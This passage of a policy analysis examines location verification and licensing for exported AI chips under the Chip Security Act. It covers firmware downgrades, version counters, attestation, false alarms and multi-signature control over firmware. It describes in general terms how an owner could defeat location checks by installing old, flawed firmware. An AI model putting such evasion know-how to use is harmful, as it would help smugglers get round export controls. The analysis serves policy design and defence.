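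The tool could in principle collect that information, because NVIDIA's recent GPUs can sign reports of their firmware. If the tool checks only a chip's identity and location, a customer could install old firmware and still pass. If that firmware had a flaw that exposed the chip's key, the customer could then move the chip and leave behind another device that uses the key to answer the checks. An audit should therefore record the firmware version and the oldest version the chip would still accept.

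The Chip Security Act would help to find a diverted chip but could not switch it off. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Act, wants stronger controls and plans to propose a law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports this plan, citing an interview in *MIT Technology Review*.

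Foster has not published a text, so it is unclear whether the licence check would be in firmware or in the chip's circuits. If it were in firmware, the law would need to require a raised version counter and proof that it had risen, and would have the same difficulty with chips already sold. If it were in the circuits, it might take several years for licensed chips to make up most of those in use.

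### Preventing a downgrade and detecting one

A version counter can prevent a downgrade even if nobody is watching. Attestation can only detect one, after which somebody has to act. The policies need these in different combinations:

| Policy | Does the chip have to refuse old firmware? | Does somebody have to check its version? |
|---|---|---|
| Site audits and inventories | No | No |
| Ping-based location checks | It helps, but isn't essential if somebody follows up missing or outdated reports | Yes, at every check |
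| Fleet Intelligence, for location audits | As for pings | Yes, if old firmware could expose the chip's key |
| Offline licensing in firmware | Yes | Yes, to confirm that the counter has risen |
| CNAS's security module | Yes | No, if the module itself can learn the current version |
| Embedded off-switch | Not for the licence check | Only if licences depend on other firmware features |

Detection burdens owners less, because a regulator can lower a minimum that it set too high. It also works for a chip whose maker has never raised a counter, provided the chip can produce a trustworthy report.

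If a chip in Malaysia stops responding to location checks, officials can question its owner, inspect the site and block further sales. If the chip is already in China, they know something has gone wrong, but the chip still works. So a government that mainly wants to identify smugglers and cut off their supply could rely on detection, but making smuggled chips useless would require downgrade prevention.

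Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose 100,000 GPUs report once a week and 0.5 per cent miss a report because of repairs, network faults or power cuts. Investigators would face 500 innocent cases every week, and a few downgraded chips could easily go unnoticed among them. Huizenga's amendment would allow companies a reasonable time to repair a mechanism before reporting a failure. A fixed deadline would prevent an owner from passing off a deliberate downgrade as an indefinite repair.

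### Who controls the minimum version

Every scheme in which chips refuse old firmware gives someone the power to decide when a firmware version stops working. Regulators, chip owners, manufacturers and foreign governments have reasons to distrust one another with that power.

A regulator might not trust the manufacturer, because the manufacturer also wants to please its customers. DJI dropped its own no-fly zones in the United States, and a chip maker could sign new firmware that lacks the location check. Petrie thinks manufacturers probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they might avoid refusing customers for fear of bad publicity, though they could still distribute licences through their existing servers. The same conflict of interest could make a manufacturer slow to block old firmware that its biggest customers prefer.

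Chip owners have reason to fear that someone will raise the minimum firmware version too soon and leave them with slower or faulty firmware. They would also have to trust the regulator not to bundle unrelated restrictions with an urgent security fix.

Some critics think the mechanism could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could obtain location data from chips in government, military and business systems, or use the mechanism to disable the chips. It assumes that chips sold in the US and allied countries would have the same mechanism as exported chips. Huizenga's amendment exempts chips in the US, but a manufacturer might still find it cheaper to make one version for everyone.

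The warning also applies to version counters, because attackers could forge increases. But without downgrade protection, attackers could bring back a flaw in the location check after the manufacturer had fixed it. The risk of forged increases is a reason to restrict who can raise the counter and to test the mechanism well before making it compulsory.

Industry also doubts that location requirements are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unfeasible, according to Infobae. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. Infobae also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found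 ping-based checks to be the cheapest option under the bill.

Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that NVIDIA can't locate its chips at all, but it doesn't show that a location check would work against a determined owner with old firmware and physical access. A customer who wants to keep buying from NVIDIA has good reason to leave the tool running, but a smuggler doesn't. The industry's doubts are therefore more convincing about schemes that have to control hostile owners.

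A Chinese buyer might see a licensed chip as having a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to control it. An American company could raise the minimum firmware version, an American regulator could withhold the licence, and the buyer could not undo either decision. Publishing the firmware's code would let the buyer look for hidden functions but would not remove those powers. Huizenga's amendment would also let the Commerce Department require different mechanisms for different regions and customers, so a foreign buyer could not assume that its chips had the same firmware as everyone else's.

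This is a serious problem for any agreement between rival states. China would have little reason to accept chips that the US could disable on its own. If China could lower the minimum version, the US would have little reason to rely on it.

### Shared signing and its costs

Requiring several signatures is one way to divide this power. Petrie suggests that a chip could accept a licence only if several regulators, or a set fraction of them such as two-thirds, had signed it. He proposes this mainly so that a thief with one regulator's key couldn't issue licences. The same arrangement could apply to firmware releases and increases in the version counter.

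Suppose a manufacturer, a regulator and an independent body each hold a key, and a chip requires any two signatures. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of theft in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent

This is about a thirtieth of the risk with a single key. The figures are invented, and the real benefit would be smaller if all three organisations used the same security products or hired from the same few firms.

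Requiring more signatures also makes delays more likely. If each organisation can respond to an urgent request 95 per cent of the time, at least two of the three can respond about 99 per cent of the time, but all three can respond only about 86 per cent of the time. Rival governments might insist on requiring every signature because it gives each party a veto, but any one party could then block a fix that the others urgently needed.

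The signers also need to agree on what each signature permits. If the manufacturer could release firmware alone, it could remove the location check in version 7. If it could raise the counter alone, it could lock owners out of version 6 before they had tested version 7. A reasonable compromise would let the manufacturer and the regulator approve a new release together, but require a third signature, from a body that owners trust, to raise the counter. Security fixes could then go out fairly quickly, while raising the counter, which is irreversible, would take longer. Until then, the old version would remain usable, including by anyone who could bypass its location check.

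Each signer would need funding for secure equipment, on-call staff and enough expertise to examine the firmware, because a body that signs whatever the manufacturer sends adds little protection. Petrie notes that an employee could put a back door into the manufacturer's firmware, and the other signers would catch this only if they looked for it. NVIDIA would have to show its code to at least one outsider and perhaps, under a treaty, to a foreign government.

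Existing chips would be difficult to include. Their permanent start-up code presumably accepts firmware with the manufacturer's signature alone, and no update can change that code. A firmware update could add a rule requiring two signatures on later updates, but the manufacturer could still sign a newer version without the rule, and an owner able to write directly to the chip's firmware memory could install it. Regulators and owners would therefore still have to trust the manufacturer for chips already in data centres.
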